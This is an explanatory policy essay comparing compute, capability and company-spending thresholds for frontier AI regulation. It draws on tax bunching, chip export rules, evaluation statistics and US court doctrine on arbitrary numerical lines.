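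Some people still report incomes in ranges where earning less would have left them with more money after tax. The later version of the study, *Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities*, uses these cases to measure frictions, the obstacles that stop people from adjusting. The frictions were large, and most taxpayers in those ranges did not respond to the incentive to earn less.

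Large AI developers probably face fewer such obstacles. They choose the number of parameters and training tokens and can pay for legal advice. *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions*, a study of small businesses in South Africa, found that firms with paid tax advisers bunched more sharply, mainly because they faced lower frictions.

In the same study, the firms seemed to treat the lowest kink in the tax schedule as if it were a notch. At a kink, the tax rate on additional income rises but the total bill does not jump. The even charge on compute has a kink at 10^24, where it starts, so some developers might stop just below that point to avoid the system altogether, even though the charge just above it would be very small.

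Computer chips are an example closer to AI. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that reached certain limits on both processing performance and how fast they exchange data with other chips. The second limit was 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the speed of Nvidia's A100. Nvidia designed a version for China, the A800, which exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second but calculated just as fast. It later made a similar version of its more powerful H100, called the H800. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s.

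A year later the United States dropped the limit on data exchange and blocked both chips. The new rules were more graduated, with a lighter procedure for some chips in a middle range of performance. One of the thresholds for that range was a performance score of 2,400, calculated by multiplying a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number it processes. The additional tier gave Nvidia another threshold to design for, and its next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368.

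No comparable evidence of bunching appears to exist for model training, where it would be hard to detect. Tax researchers can look for it in large sets of administrative records, but CSIS counted only about eighteen models above 10^25 FLOP, and developers seldom publish how much compute they used. An outsider whose estimate could be wrong by 30 percent can't tell whether a model finished 1 percent below the threshold or 10 percent above it.

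The incentives also differ. Nvidia stood to lose sales of its best chips in a very large market. A company that crosses a compute threshold can still sell its model, but has to spend more on safety and paperwork. For a leading developer, that cost may be tiny compared with the value of a better model. A smaller company close to the line has more reason to stay below it. B's developer could save the whole $5 million by leaving out less than 1 percent of its training text. Under the even charge, the same cut would save about $8,700.

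### More steps, more lines

A critic can reply that a rule with three steps has three arbitrary lines instead of one. Developers near 10^24 and 10^26 could then make the same complaint as B's developer. Each complaint would be weaker because each jump is only a third as large, but this answers the boundary objection only if its force depends on how much is at stake. Someone who thinks that any difference in the treatment of like cases is unjust will still object to steps of any size.

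Some duties can't grow gradually. A developer can't partly report an incident, and a partly secured model is still easy to steal. The AI Kill Switch Act, another House bill of July 2026, would require companies to be able to shut their systems down, which a company either can or can't do. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it would cover only systems that are offered to others, cost more than $100 million in computing to train, and earned the operator at least $500 million in the previous year.

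Legislators can sometimes deal with this by imposing light duties on everyone in the lowest tier. Incident reporting takes little work unless something goes wrong, so California and the FRONTIER Act require it of every frontier developer. Legislators can also vary how often a duty applies or how thorough it has to be. The FRONTIER Act requires no outside scrutiny in its lowest tier, a yearly outside audit in the middle tier, and ongoing outside assessment in the highest.

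In the earlier inspection example, the chance of danger rose smoothly with compute, but the best rule was still a single line at 10^25 FLOP because an inspection cost $2 million regardless of the model's size. Suppose there were also a quick test that cost $100,000 and caught 60 percent of the dangers a full inspection would catch. With the same invented figures, the quick test would be worthwhile from about 8 × 10^23 FLOP. A full inspection would be worth the extra cost only from about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, because the quick test would already have caught most of the dangers. Two tiers would then be better than one, and both A and B would get the quick test. But the argument for the lower tier depends on the quick test being that good.

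A government could also keep one compute threshold for deciding which models to inspect, but fund the inspections with a fee that rises evenly with compute. A's developer would then pay nearly as much as B's. It might reasonably ask why it was paying for inspections that its model did not receive, although the public benefits from those inspections whichever model they cover.

### The cost in certainty

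More tiers also mean that more developers will be unsure which duties they have. Suppose models are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between about 3 × 10^23 and 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and developers can estimate their compute to within 30 percent. With one threshold at 10^25, about 9 percent of the models are close enough to it for the error to matter, compared with about 27 percent with thresholds at 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26.

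Under the even charge, errors in estimating compute would matter for nearly every model between 10^24 and 10^26, but each would have a much smaller effect. A developer that underestimated its compute by 30 percent would save about $390,000, compared with $5 million for one whose underestimate put it below the single threshold. Regulators would have to check many more totals, including those of developers far from 10^25, who now have no reason to care exactly how compute is counted. Disputes over how to count synthetic data or merged models would affect every developer's bill.

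A company usually knows its revenue, but to find its tier under the FRONTIER Act it would also have to decide which spending counts as AI development, include its affiliates and update the total as the 36-month period moved forward. The company could know before training that a model would exceed 10^26 operations and still not know which tier the company itself would be in a year later.

Kolber accepts that smooth laws aren't always better. He says the line between felonies and misdemeanours may be a sensible way to decide when police need an arrest warrant because officers can apply it easily, even though it matches the seriousness of crimes poorly. By the same reasoning, a requirement to publish a short transparency report is hardly worth dividing into steps. The case for graduating an expensive yearly audit is much stronger, since crossing the line costs a developer more and regulators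 can make the audit less frequent or less thorough.

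## Is a capability or company-size test less arbitrary?

A charge that rises with compute is still based on compute, so it can't satisfy critics who think compute is the wrong thing to measure. A legislature could instead look at what a model can do or how large the company behind it is. Capability tests come closer to measuring what legislators fear, and a company's size may stay relevant when training methods change, but both tests still need a threshold.

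### How companies write capability thresholds

AI companies have written more detailed capability thresholds than any legislature. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found such thresholds in nine of twelve published safety policies, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026).

OpenAI's framework of April 2025 has two capability levels for cyberattacks, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, either by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and use of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities". It reaches Critical if, with tools but no human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind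 of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

Anthropic has two levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. In the system card released with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2.

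California's SB 53 instead defines the harm, as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, and leaves large developers to decide which capabilities could lead to it. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes amendments to an earlier version that would have made developers disclose when a model exceeded their capability thresholds.

All of these tests answer the measure objection better than a count of operations does. A small model that could help build a weapon would be covered, and Horowitz's model that cures cancer would not be unless it also had a dangerous ability. A capability test could also distinguish Chinchilla from Gopher, which no compute threshold can do.

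Capability thresholds still leave a lot to judgement. OpenAI's levels depend on what counts as "reasonably hardened" and how many systems are "many". The tests are also proxies. Anterola and colleagues use results from a test in which a model attempts a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, and they caution that success there does not directly estimate success in real cybercrime.

### Eleven successes in twenty runs

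Suppose a regulator replaces the vague wording with a number, and a model crosses the line if it completes a simulated attack in more than 50 percent of its attempts. One model succeeds in 11 of 20 runs, or 55 percent. With so few runs, luck could easily account for the extra success. A standard formula gives the range of true success rates that fit the result:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

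Here p is the observed rate, 0.55, n is the number of runs, 20, and z is 1.96, the value for 95 percent confidence. The range is about 34 to 74 percent, so the regulator can't tell whether the model is above or below the threshold.

If 11 successes in 20 runs count as a pass, a model with a true success rate of 45 percent will cross the line about a quarter of the time, and one with a true rate of 55 percent will fall short about 41 percent of the time. More runs narrow the range around the observed rate. With 220 successes in 400 runs, the observed rate is still 55 percent, but the range is 50.1 to 59.8 percent, so even its low end is just above the line.

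No practical number of runs would reliably distinguish model A from model B. If B's extra training text raised its success rate from 49.95 to 50.05 percent, the regulator would need about 1.9 million runs of each model for the difference to normally count as statistically significant. The 50 percent line would still fall between them, so B's developer could make the same complaint as before. It could also complain that the result might have been different if the regulator had repeated the test.

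As with errors in counting compute, the uncertainty matters mostly near the threshold. If a model succeeds in all 20 runs, the range for its success rate starts at about 84 percent, so evaluators don't need more runs to know that it is above 50 percent.

### One model, two scores

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing on 3 September 2026, had a much larger difference between its results, and more runs would not have resolved it. The ARC Prize Foundation tested the model on ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like environments whose rules a player has to work out by trying things. Humans can solve all the environments. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported two scores on the same day, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent.

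The difference came from the harness, the software that gives a model the task, controls how much of its earlier attempts it can access and carries out its moves. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. It scored 99.9 percent with another harness that used OpenAI-designed features for managing the model's context, the material available to it at any moment.

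OpenAI said that Astra "saturates" the benchmark. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison between models and did not claim that Astra was a general intelligence. The two scores differ by 37 points, which is more than the difference between the lower score and the 30.2 percent that the foundation reported for Claude Opus 5 in July.

If a law had set a capability threshold at 80 percent on ARC-AGI-3, Astra would have been below it with the standard harness and far above it with OpenAI's. Astra's training compute was the same in both cases. ARC-AGI-3 is not a safety test, and no law relies on it.

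A regulator has good reason to use the standard harness to compare companies fairly, but should use the best one available to find out what a determined attacker could do, because an attacker would use it. Legislators can justify either choice by the purpose of the law, but they have to specify which harness applies. If the law sets only a score, whoever runs the test makes that choice. A better harness developed after a model's release may also put the model over the threshold without further training.

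### When a developer can't rule a level out

Tests are better at showing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. A single successful attack proves that the model can succeed, while a failure may only mean that the testers used a poor harness or prompted the model badly. A model that succeeds on 14 percent of attempts will also, by chance, fail all 20 runs of a test about 5 percent of the time, and an attacker could keep trying until it succeeded.

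OpenAI has therefore acted before it had proof. As a precaution, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in February 2026, according to the model's system card. In August, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* that the company "cannot rule out" that Astra would reach Critical and had paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet its stricter controls. On 1 September OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model, as it explains in *Path to Astra* (2026).

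As with inspections, a small chance of great harm can justify the cost of safeguards. If safeguards cost $20 million and would prevent $1 billion of harm from a model at the Critical level, they are worth applying when the model has more than a 2 percent chance of being at that level. The company would therefore be right to apply them to many models that turn out to be below that level.

In practice, the threshold is then lower than the written one, and it depends on how good the company's tests are and how much doubt the company tolerates. Two companies with identical models and the same written threshold could reach different conclusions. OpenAI's approach also makes a capability threshold resemble a compute threshold used as a first filter, because the company acts when it has reason for concern, without having to establish that the model is dangerous.

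### From abilities to expected harm

Companies' thresholds differ so much that they are often hard to compare. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold depends on whether a model would add harm "at severe scale", while OpenAI's depends on what the model can do. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could reach OpenAI's High level without crossing Google DeepMind's threshold. Anthropic's February 2026 policy had no cyber threshold.

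They propose a common minimum for cyberattacks, measured in expected harm per year. For each way of attacking:

expected harm = number of attacks × chance of success × harm per success

The harm that AI adds is the total harm with AI minus the total without it. In an invented example, criminals without AI make 10,000 attempts a year and succeed in 2 percent of them. Each success causes $5 million of damage, for a total of $1 billion. With AI, they make 12,000 attempts and succeed in 3 percent, which raises the total to $1.8 billion, so AI adds $800 million of damage.

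The proposal then adjusts for how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for ordinary public access through the developer's servers, lower for restricted access, and possibly higher for open weights, which anyone can download and modify. The same model would add $1.2 billion with a factor of 1.5 for open weights, but $200 million with a factor of 0.25 for restricted access. A threshold of $1 billion would cover only the open release. This is an advantage over compute and a bare test of ability, which don't change with the form of release.

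The drawback is that the calculation relies on many uncertain figures. If an attack has five stages and each has an 80 percent chance of success, given that the earlier ones succeeded, the whole attack succeeds about 33 percent of the time. If the chance per stage is 75 percent, the result is 24 percent, and if it is 85 percent, the result is 44 percent. An error of five percentage points either way at each stage therefore produces a range whose top is nearly double its bottom.

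The proposal starts from an estimate of about $500 billion a year in worldwide cybercrime, with a 90 percent confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. An extra $1 billion would be only 0.2 percent of the central figure, too small to detect given that uncertainty. Anterola and colleagues also warn that an annual total is not directly comparable with SB 53's $1 billion, which applies to a single incident. They present their settings as illustrative, not validated.

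For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to support any numerical minimum. The objection that a threshold's placement is arbitrary therefore remains unanswered for one of the dangers legislators mention most. For automated AI research, they would measure the usual trend in the pace of AI progress and check whether a new model breaks it, rather than estimate harm.

### Late tests and dependent testers

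Even a perfect capability test may come too late. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that developers can estimate compute before training, but get the results of capability tests only after development and learn about a model's effects on society only after release. A law can't sensibly require a developer to handle training data in a certain way if the developer finds out only after training that the law applies.

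Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, want regulation to help people discover dangerous abilities before or as they emerge. A law that applied only to models already known to be dangerous would give developers no duty to find out whether their models are dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that such abilities are likely to arise during training, when they are hardest to measure.

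Developers also run many of the tests themselves, often with private methods that outsiders can't check. If companies alone decide whether a law covers them, many may decide that it doesn't. The California report gives an earlier AI policy in New York as an example of this problem.

Hiring an outside tester only partly solves this. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes Rif Saurous of METR, who told a California Senate hearing in 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories. A panel of experts advising Newsom suggested in November that the state license auditors and consider assigning them to companies. Government testing can be just as hard to check. In September 2026, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the federal government's voluntary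 testing framework was confidential and that nobody had to publish the results.

Experts disagree about which measure outsiders can verify more easily. Heim and Koessler favour compute because a cloud company can see how much computing a customer uses. The California report suggests that outsiders may be able to reproduce a capability test, whereas checking compute may require monitoring the developer's hardware. Both can be right, because a developer that rents its chips leaves records with the cloud company while one that owns them may not, and a released model is easier to test than an unreleased one.

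### Regulating the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the large companies at the frontier, rather than use compute or capability to decide whom the law covers. They counted five to ten such companies in the United States and suggested annual spending on AI research or on computing as a possible trigger. American law already regulates companies this way in banking and insurance, where products also change quickly.

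They accept that the law often relies on proxies, but argue that training compute is becoming a worse one. In September 2024, the month of Newsom's veto, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. A much smaller version, o1-mini, could outperform many leading models in mathematics and coding, although it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's 10^26 compute threshold. A spending threshold would have covered OpenAI whichever model it released.

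A company threshold would also avoid some questions about which models are covered. Suppose a developer uses a model above the compute line to discover a more efficient design, then trains a new model of that design with compute below the line. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the new model should count as covered because a covered model helped to invent it, and whether the answer changes if human researchers did much of the work. Under a company threshold, nobody has to decide, because the same company is responsible for both models.

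Some dangers aren't tied to any one model. A company can lose valuable algorithmic secrets or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. Regulating the company lets officials ask about these risks directly.

A spending threshold can also separate similar companies. Michigan's House Bill 4668, as Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* describes it, would cover any company that had spent at least $100 million over the past year, including at least $5 million on one model. At Heim and Koessler's price of about $7 million for 10^25 operations, model A would cost $6.9 million and model B $7.1 million. Both would meet the $5 million condition, so whether the law covered their developers would depend on what else those companies had spent. The bill would remove the unfairness between A and B, but it would create another between companies that spend $99 million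 and $101 million a year, which may be alike in every way that matters.

A company could also stay under the threshold by moving some of its spending into the next year. And as developers find cheaper methods, a small company may train a dangerous model without reaching the threshold. The California report cites DeepSeek as proof that small organisations can build influential and potentially risky models, and regards general company-level thresholds as undesirable for now. It notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are themselves small by some measures, such as number of employees, while a huge company in another industry might exceed the threshold while only experimenting with AI.

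This criticism applies most strongly to headcount and total revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan's threshold would count only AI spending, so it would include a laboratory with few employees and exclude a supermarket chain trying out a chatbot. It would still miss a dangerous model that was cheap to develop, as a compute threshold might. The Carnegie Endowment noted in 2025 that DeepSeek's latest models fell below California's threshold, although US government testers had found them far easier to hijack than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

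Revenue is a particularly poor guide to danger, because a laboratory can train a powerful model with investors' money before it sells anything. It is a better guide to who can afford an audit, and the revenue tiers in the state laws use it for that purpose. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) reports that California adds together the revenue of a developer and its affiliates. A rich parent company therefore can't avoid the revenue test by putting its laboratory in a small subsidiary.

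Newsom's panel has proposed a different kind of company-level limit, which Wiblin describes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. The state could limit the computing power a company uses for AI research done by AI systems. This would apply to the activity that worries the panel rather than to finished models. But officials would have to decide how much of a project counts as AI research by AI when people choose the questions and check the answers. The proposal was not law in early December 2026.

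### Putting the tests together

The California report's main advice is to choose a measure that fits the law's purpose. Revenue or headcount suits a law meant to spare start-ups, capability tests suit one meant to prevent misuse, and the number of users suits one concerned with disruption across society. It then asks when each quantity becomes known, how hard it is to measure and whether outsiders can check it. On those questions the options compare roughly as follows:

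| Basis of the test | When a developer can know the result | What an outsider needs to check it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training, as an estimate | Records of chip use | Computing after release, and how widely people use the model |
| Capability | Usually after training | Access to the model and an agreed test | Abilities that the test fails to bring out |
| The company's AI spending | When it sets its budget, as an estimate | The company's accounts | Dangerous models from small spenders |
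| Number of users | After release | Usage data, which developers of open models may not have | Harm from a model with few users |

No option in the table is best on every criterion. The report concludes that legislators should not use compute alone and that, if they use it at all, it may work best as an inexpensive first filter. It finds tests of risk and of impact promising but not yet ready to be used alone, because nobody has settled which evaluations to trust. It also recommends letting legislators replace the measure itself, since changing 10^26 to another number would not help if compute stopped being a useful guide. LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, also prefers compute combined with other measures to company-level thresholds for now.

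How a law combines the tests matters as much as which ones it includes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a compute line covers 80 percent of dangerous models and 30 percent of harmless ones, that a capability test catches 70 percent and 10 percent, and that the two make their mistakes independently:

| Rule | Dangerous models covered | Harmless models covered |
|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 80% | 30% |
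| Capability alone | 70% | 10% |
| Both required | 56% | 3% |
| Either is enough | 94% | 37% |

Regulating only the models that meet both criteria exempts nearly all the harmless ones but misses almost half of the dangerous ones. Testing only the models above a compute line, and reserving the heavier duties for those that do badly, has the same effect. The EU's power to designate models below 10^25 moves its law towards the last row. SB 53 instead applies some duties, such as publishing a safety framework, only to developers who exceed both the compute and revenue lines.

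Another way to combine tests is to let the capability threshold change over time. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have a federal testing centre develop a "dynamic definition" based on the capabilities relevant to the risks. Regulators could then update the threshold without a new statute. But if they set it relative to the best current models, a model could fall below it because its competitors had improved, even though it could help someone build a weapon just as well as before.

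By November 2026 the discussion in California had moved from choosing a threshold to implementing one. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, Ziosi, Singer and colleagues (2026) treat the choice of which companies to cover as one of the early decisions that will shape the law for years. They support letting companies design their own safety practices as long as public bodies can verify their claims, and say that California needs a stronger evaluation system for this. Some contributors have since joined companies with an interest in which companies the law covers. Dean Ball, who advised on the report, now works at OpenAI, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped write it and co-led the 2025 California report, is at Anthropic.

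## What reasons do courts demand for a number?

A company disadvantaged by a compute or capability threshold can ask a court to strike it down as arbitrary. Judges use that word more narrowly than critics do, and the reasons they require depend on who set the number. In the United States, a legislature needs almost no justification, while an agency has to explain its choice and show that the explanation fits the evidence. The EU legislature must have objective grounds for its choice but has wide discretion. The main cases on this kind of line-drawing concern mortgages, television stations, steelworks and online shops, so applying them to compute thresholds requires some analogy.

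### Fifty-nine months or sixty

In the 1920s Kentucky taxed the registration of mortgages at 20 cents for every $100 of debt, but only if the loan ran for at least five years. A gas company that registered $18,805,000 of bonds had to pay $37,610. It sued, and in *Louisville Gas Co. v. Coleman* (1928) the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the tax 5–4. Justice Sutherland wrote for the majority that two loans might be identical except that one fell due in 60 months and the other in 59.

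The majority's complaint was narrower than the boundary objection it resembles. The majority accepted that Kentucky could charge long loans more, because registration protects the lender for longer, but not that this difference could justify charging short loans nothing. It objected to the sudden jump in tax at the cutoff, which a tax that rose with the length of the loan would have avoided.

Oliver Wendell Holmes argued in dissent that if the law may distinguish night from day or childhood from maturity, someone has to fix a point between them, and that any point looks arbitrary to a person who ignores the need for one. Because there is no mathematical or logical way to fix the exact point, he wrote, judges should accept the legislature's choice unless it is "very wide of any reasonable mark".

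Holmes did look for a reason for the line's rough position. He reasoned that large companies borrowed for long terms, using securities that easily escaped taxation, while people in need borrowed for short terms against their houses. He thought five years separated the two groups well enough, and that a few exceptions would not make the law bad. Under his test, the boundary objection always fails, and the placement objection succeeds only if the line's placement is a gross mistake.

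Justice Brandeis, also dissenting, listed numbers the court had already upheld. One state inspected mines with six workers but not those with five, and another inspected hotels with 50 rooms but not those with 49. Under an Illinois inheritance tax, a person left $10,000 kept $9,700, while a person left $10,001 kept $9,600.96.

Holmes's view has since prevailed. In *Village of Belle Terre v. Boraas* (1974), the Supreme Court quoted his dissent when it upheld a village rule that barred more than two unrelated people from sharing a house.

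### Any conceivable reason

American courts now apply rational-basis review to economic and social laws that don't touch fundamental rights or single out groups such as races. The leading case on line-drawing is *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993). Congress had required cable television systems to get a local franchise, but exempted systems that served only buildings under common ownership and did not use public streets. Companies that used one satellite dish to serve several separately owned buildings said the distinction made no sense. A lower court asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and cable, for a justification. The FCC knew of none beyond those that one of the judges had suggested.

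The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law anyway, because it could think of reasons for it itself. Cable systems serving buildings with a common owner might tend to be small, and tenants might bargain better through a single landlord. Where the buildings had different owners, the first company to put a satellite dish on one roof could connect the neighbouring buildings for the cost of a few feet of cable and undercut any competitor. The court did not ask whether Congress had thought of these reasons or whether they were true.

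According to the court's official summary of *Federal Communications Commission v. Beach Communications, Inc.*, legislators may rely on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data". The challenger has to rule out every conceivable reason for the law, and judges should be especially restrained when a legislature has to draw a line. Justice Stevens agreed with the result but called this standard "tantamount to no review at all".

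A developer that challenged the 10^26 threshold in California, New York or Illinois on these grounds would almost certainly lose. It would have to show that nobody could reasonably think models above the line need more oversight than models below it. The state could defend the law with far less than Heim and Koessler's case for compute as a first filter. Hooker's finding that the threshold lacks clear scientific support would not defeat the law, because a legislature may rely on speculation. The states' borrowing of the number from an executive order would not matter either, because the legislators' actual motive is irrelevant. A court would give even less weight to the objection that two nearly identical models can fall on opposite sides of 10^26.

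A free speech claim could get a stricter test, and the Supreme Court left such a claim open in *Beach*. California makes frontier developers publish reports, and a developer might argue that the state is forcing it to speak. Under a stricter test, the state might have to produce evidence instead of just a conceivable reason. But the developer would be attacking the duty to publish, and its argument would be much the same if the threshold were 10^25 or 10^27 operations.

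### When a law is too vague

The American constitution also gives legislators a reason to use numbers. Under the void-for-vagueness doctrine, a court can strike down a law that doesn't give people fair notice of what it forbids or that lets officials enforce it as they please. In *United States v. L. Cohen Grocery Co.* (1921), the Supreme Court struck down a wartime law that made it a crime to charge an "unjust or unreasonable" price for necessities. A grocer could not have known which price a jury would find unreasonable. A fixed maximum price for sugar would have avoided this problem, even if it had been set too high or too low.

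SB 1047's "unreasonable risk" resembles the grocer's "unreasonable" price, but a challenge to the bill might well have failed. Holmes wrote in *Nash v. United States* (1913), an antitrust case, that a person's fate under the law often depends on correctly judging a matter of degree. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court said it tolerates more vagueness in business regulation because companies can study the law beforehand and ask officials what it means. Laws with civil penalties can also be less precise than those with criminal penalties.

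A threshold of 10^26 operations gives nearly every developer fair notice of whether the law applies. The vagueness doctrine could still help a developer whose total depends on a disputed way of counting operations, but that developer would do better to argue that the law is unclear in its own case than that the whole statute is void. If a legislature replaced the number with "dangerously capable models", it would avoid the complaint that the law treats nearly identical models differently, but the statute would be easier to challenge as vague.

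### An agency has to explain itself

American agencies face a harder test than legislatures. The Administrative Procedure Act lets courts set aside an agency's decision if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The usual reference is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The federal road safety agency had dropped a rule requiring cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts, because most manufacturers planned to install belts that drivers could detach. The Supreme Court rejected the decision, partly because the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone. An agency has to consider the relevant factors and give an explanation that doesn't contradict its own evidence.

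The FCC has lost several cases about numbers on these grounds. In *Sinclair Broadcast Group v. FCC* (2002), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, reviewed a limit on owning two television stations in the same local market. A company could buy a second station only if one of the pair was outside the top four and eight independently owned stations, which the FCC called "voices", would remain. Sinclair complained that the FCC had "plucked the number eight out of thin air".

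The court declined to decide whether eight was a good number. It said that judges seldom review where an agency draws a line unless the line is "patently unreasonable" and unrelated to the problem. It objected instead to what the FCC had counted. Another FCC rule, on owning both radio and television stations, counted newspapers, radio stations and cable systems as voices, but this one counted only broadcast television, and the FCC never explained the difference. The FCC had relied on a survey showing that most Americans got their news from television, but the survey did not distinguish broadcast television from cable. The court sent the rule back for the FCC to reconsider.

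Sinclair challenged where the threshold was set (a placement objection) but won on what was counted toward it (a measure objection). An agency would make a similar mistake if it counted the operations used in fine-tuning in one AI rule and ignored them in another without explaining why.

### Treating unequal things as equal

Two years later another appeals court, the Third Circuit, sent back three sets of FCC limits in *Prometheus Radio Project v. FCC* (2004). The Department of Justice's *FCC v. Prometheus*, a petition asking the Supreme Court to reverse the decision, describes what the court found lacking. The government was the losing side, so it had no reason to exaggerate the faults:

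| What the FCC limited | Where it drew the lines | What the court found unjustified |
|---|---|---|
| Owning different media together, such as a newspaper and a broadcaster | Banned in markets with up to three television stations, partly limited with four to eight, unlimited with nine or more | An index of diversity gave every outlet of the same type equal weight and the internet too much, and the rule allowed some combinations that generally scored worse than banned ones |
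| Owning several television stations | Two in markets with up to 17 stations, three in larger markets | The FCC treated stations as equal whatever their audience |
| Owning several radio stations | A limit that rose with the number of stations in the market | The FCC counted stations instead of listeners |

The television rule shows how equal weights can mislead. The FCC wanted to preserve six competitors of equal size, and 18 stations with three to each owner leave six. Antitrust officials measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share of the market and adding the results. Six equal companies score about 1,667, below the 1,800 at which officials then called a market highly concentrated. But suppose the six owners have 30, 25, 15, 10, 10 and 10 percent of the audience:

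30² + 25² + 15² + 10² + 10² + 10² = 2,050

A market that satisfied the FCC's count could therefore still be highly concentrated. Compute thresholds also count an operation the same whether a developer uses it well or wastes it. Chinchilla, for example, outperformed Gopher with the same amount of training compute. An agency would have to explain why the simpler count was still good enough, for instance because regulators can check it before training ends.

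The radio limits also show that a court can demand reasons for a number from an agency even when it wouldn't demand them from a legislature. Congress told the FCC to adopt the limits in 1996. When the FCC later reviewed its rules and kept them, the court still asked for a reasoned analysis. One of the three judges dissented, arguing that his colleagues had replaced the agency's policy judgment with their own.

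### Thirty percent, twice

The clearest failure of a number came in the D.C. Circuit's *Comcast Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (2009). Since 1993 the FCC had barred any cable company from serving more than 30 percent of subscribers, because a larger one might be able to ruin a television channel by refusing to carry it. To calculate the limit, the FCC estimated how much of the market a new channel needed to be able to reach:

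share of the market needed = subscribers needed ÷ total subscribers ÷ share of reachable subscribers the channel actually gets

In 1999 the FCC estimated that a channel needed 15 million of about 80 million subscribers, which it rounded up to 20 percent. It expected a channel to get only half the subscribers of the companies that carried it, so the channel needed access to 0.20 ÷ 0.50, or 40 percent of the market. This suggests that one company could safely control 60 percent. The FCC chose half that, 30 percent, in case the two largest companies refused a channel together. The court rejected that reasoning in 2001 because the FCC had no evidence of such collusion.

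The FCC then repeated the calculation with new figures. A channel now needed 19.03 million of 96 million subscribers and would get only 27.42 percent of those it could reach:

19.03 ÷ 96 ÷ 0.2742 ≈ 0.72

The FCC put this at 70 percent, which left 30 percent for the largest cable company. That was the same limit as before, although the reasoning behind it had changed completely. Judge Ginsburg remarked on the coincidence with "mirabile dictu", Latin for "wonderful to relate".

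The court cancelled the rule because the FCC had left out evidence of competition from satellite companies. These companies had grown to about a third of the market, and almost half of their customers had switched from cable, but some of the FCC's data ended in 2001. The FCC said that this competition would be difficult to include in its calculation. The court replied that difficulty can justify simplifying a problem but not ignoring something so obviously relevant, especially when the court had already told the agency to consider it.

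Congress had made all these cases harder than usual for the FCC by requiring the cable limit to reflect a changing market and telling the FCC to review its broadcasting rules regularly. *Zimmer Radio of Mid-Missouri, Inc. v. FCC* (2025), an appeal over those broadcasting rules, quotes the Supreme Court's explanation that the reviews stop rules from surviving "simply through inertia". An agency without such a duty would have more freedom to leave a number unchanged. In *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021), the Supreme Court also said that agencies don't need perfect data and generally don't have to commission their own studies.

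### The same number from three sources

President Biden's executive order used 10^26 as a placeholder until the Commerce Department defined which models had to be reported. If the department had adopted 10^26 permanently in a regulation and explained only that the President had used it, a court would probably have sent the regulation back. If Congress had put the same number in a statute without giving reasons, the court would have upheld it. The President's own choice would have been hard to challenge for lack of explanation, because the Supreme Court decided in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the Administrative Procedure Act does not cover the President.

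The department would have needed evidence that compute is related to the dangers it was worried about, and a reason for setting the threshold near the frontier instead of far below it. It would not have had to explain why it chose 10^26 over 1.1 × 10^26. If companies had submitted evidence about better training methods or about models that reason at length before answering, the department would have had to respond, for example by saying that such models were still rare and that it would revisit the question.

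An agency that adopted the 10^26 threshold again in late 2026 would need a stronger justification than in 2023, because small reasoning models such as o1-mini now exist. It could argue that the threshold still picks out most of the models that matter and is easy to check. But if it said that these developments are hard to measure and then left them out, it would repeat the FCC's mistake with satellite television.

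An agency also has to show that Congress gave it the power to choose the number. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that this became harder in 2024, when the Supreme Court decided in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* that judges no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The paper gives the example of a law on the energy efficiency of "small electric motors". In 2010 the Department of Energy decided that the term covered motors of up to three horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above one horsepower was not small. In 2011 a court sided with the department because the law was unclear and its reading was reasonable. Today judges would decide for themselves which reading was better.

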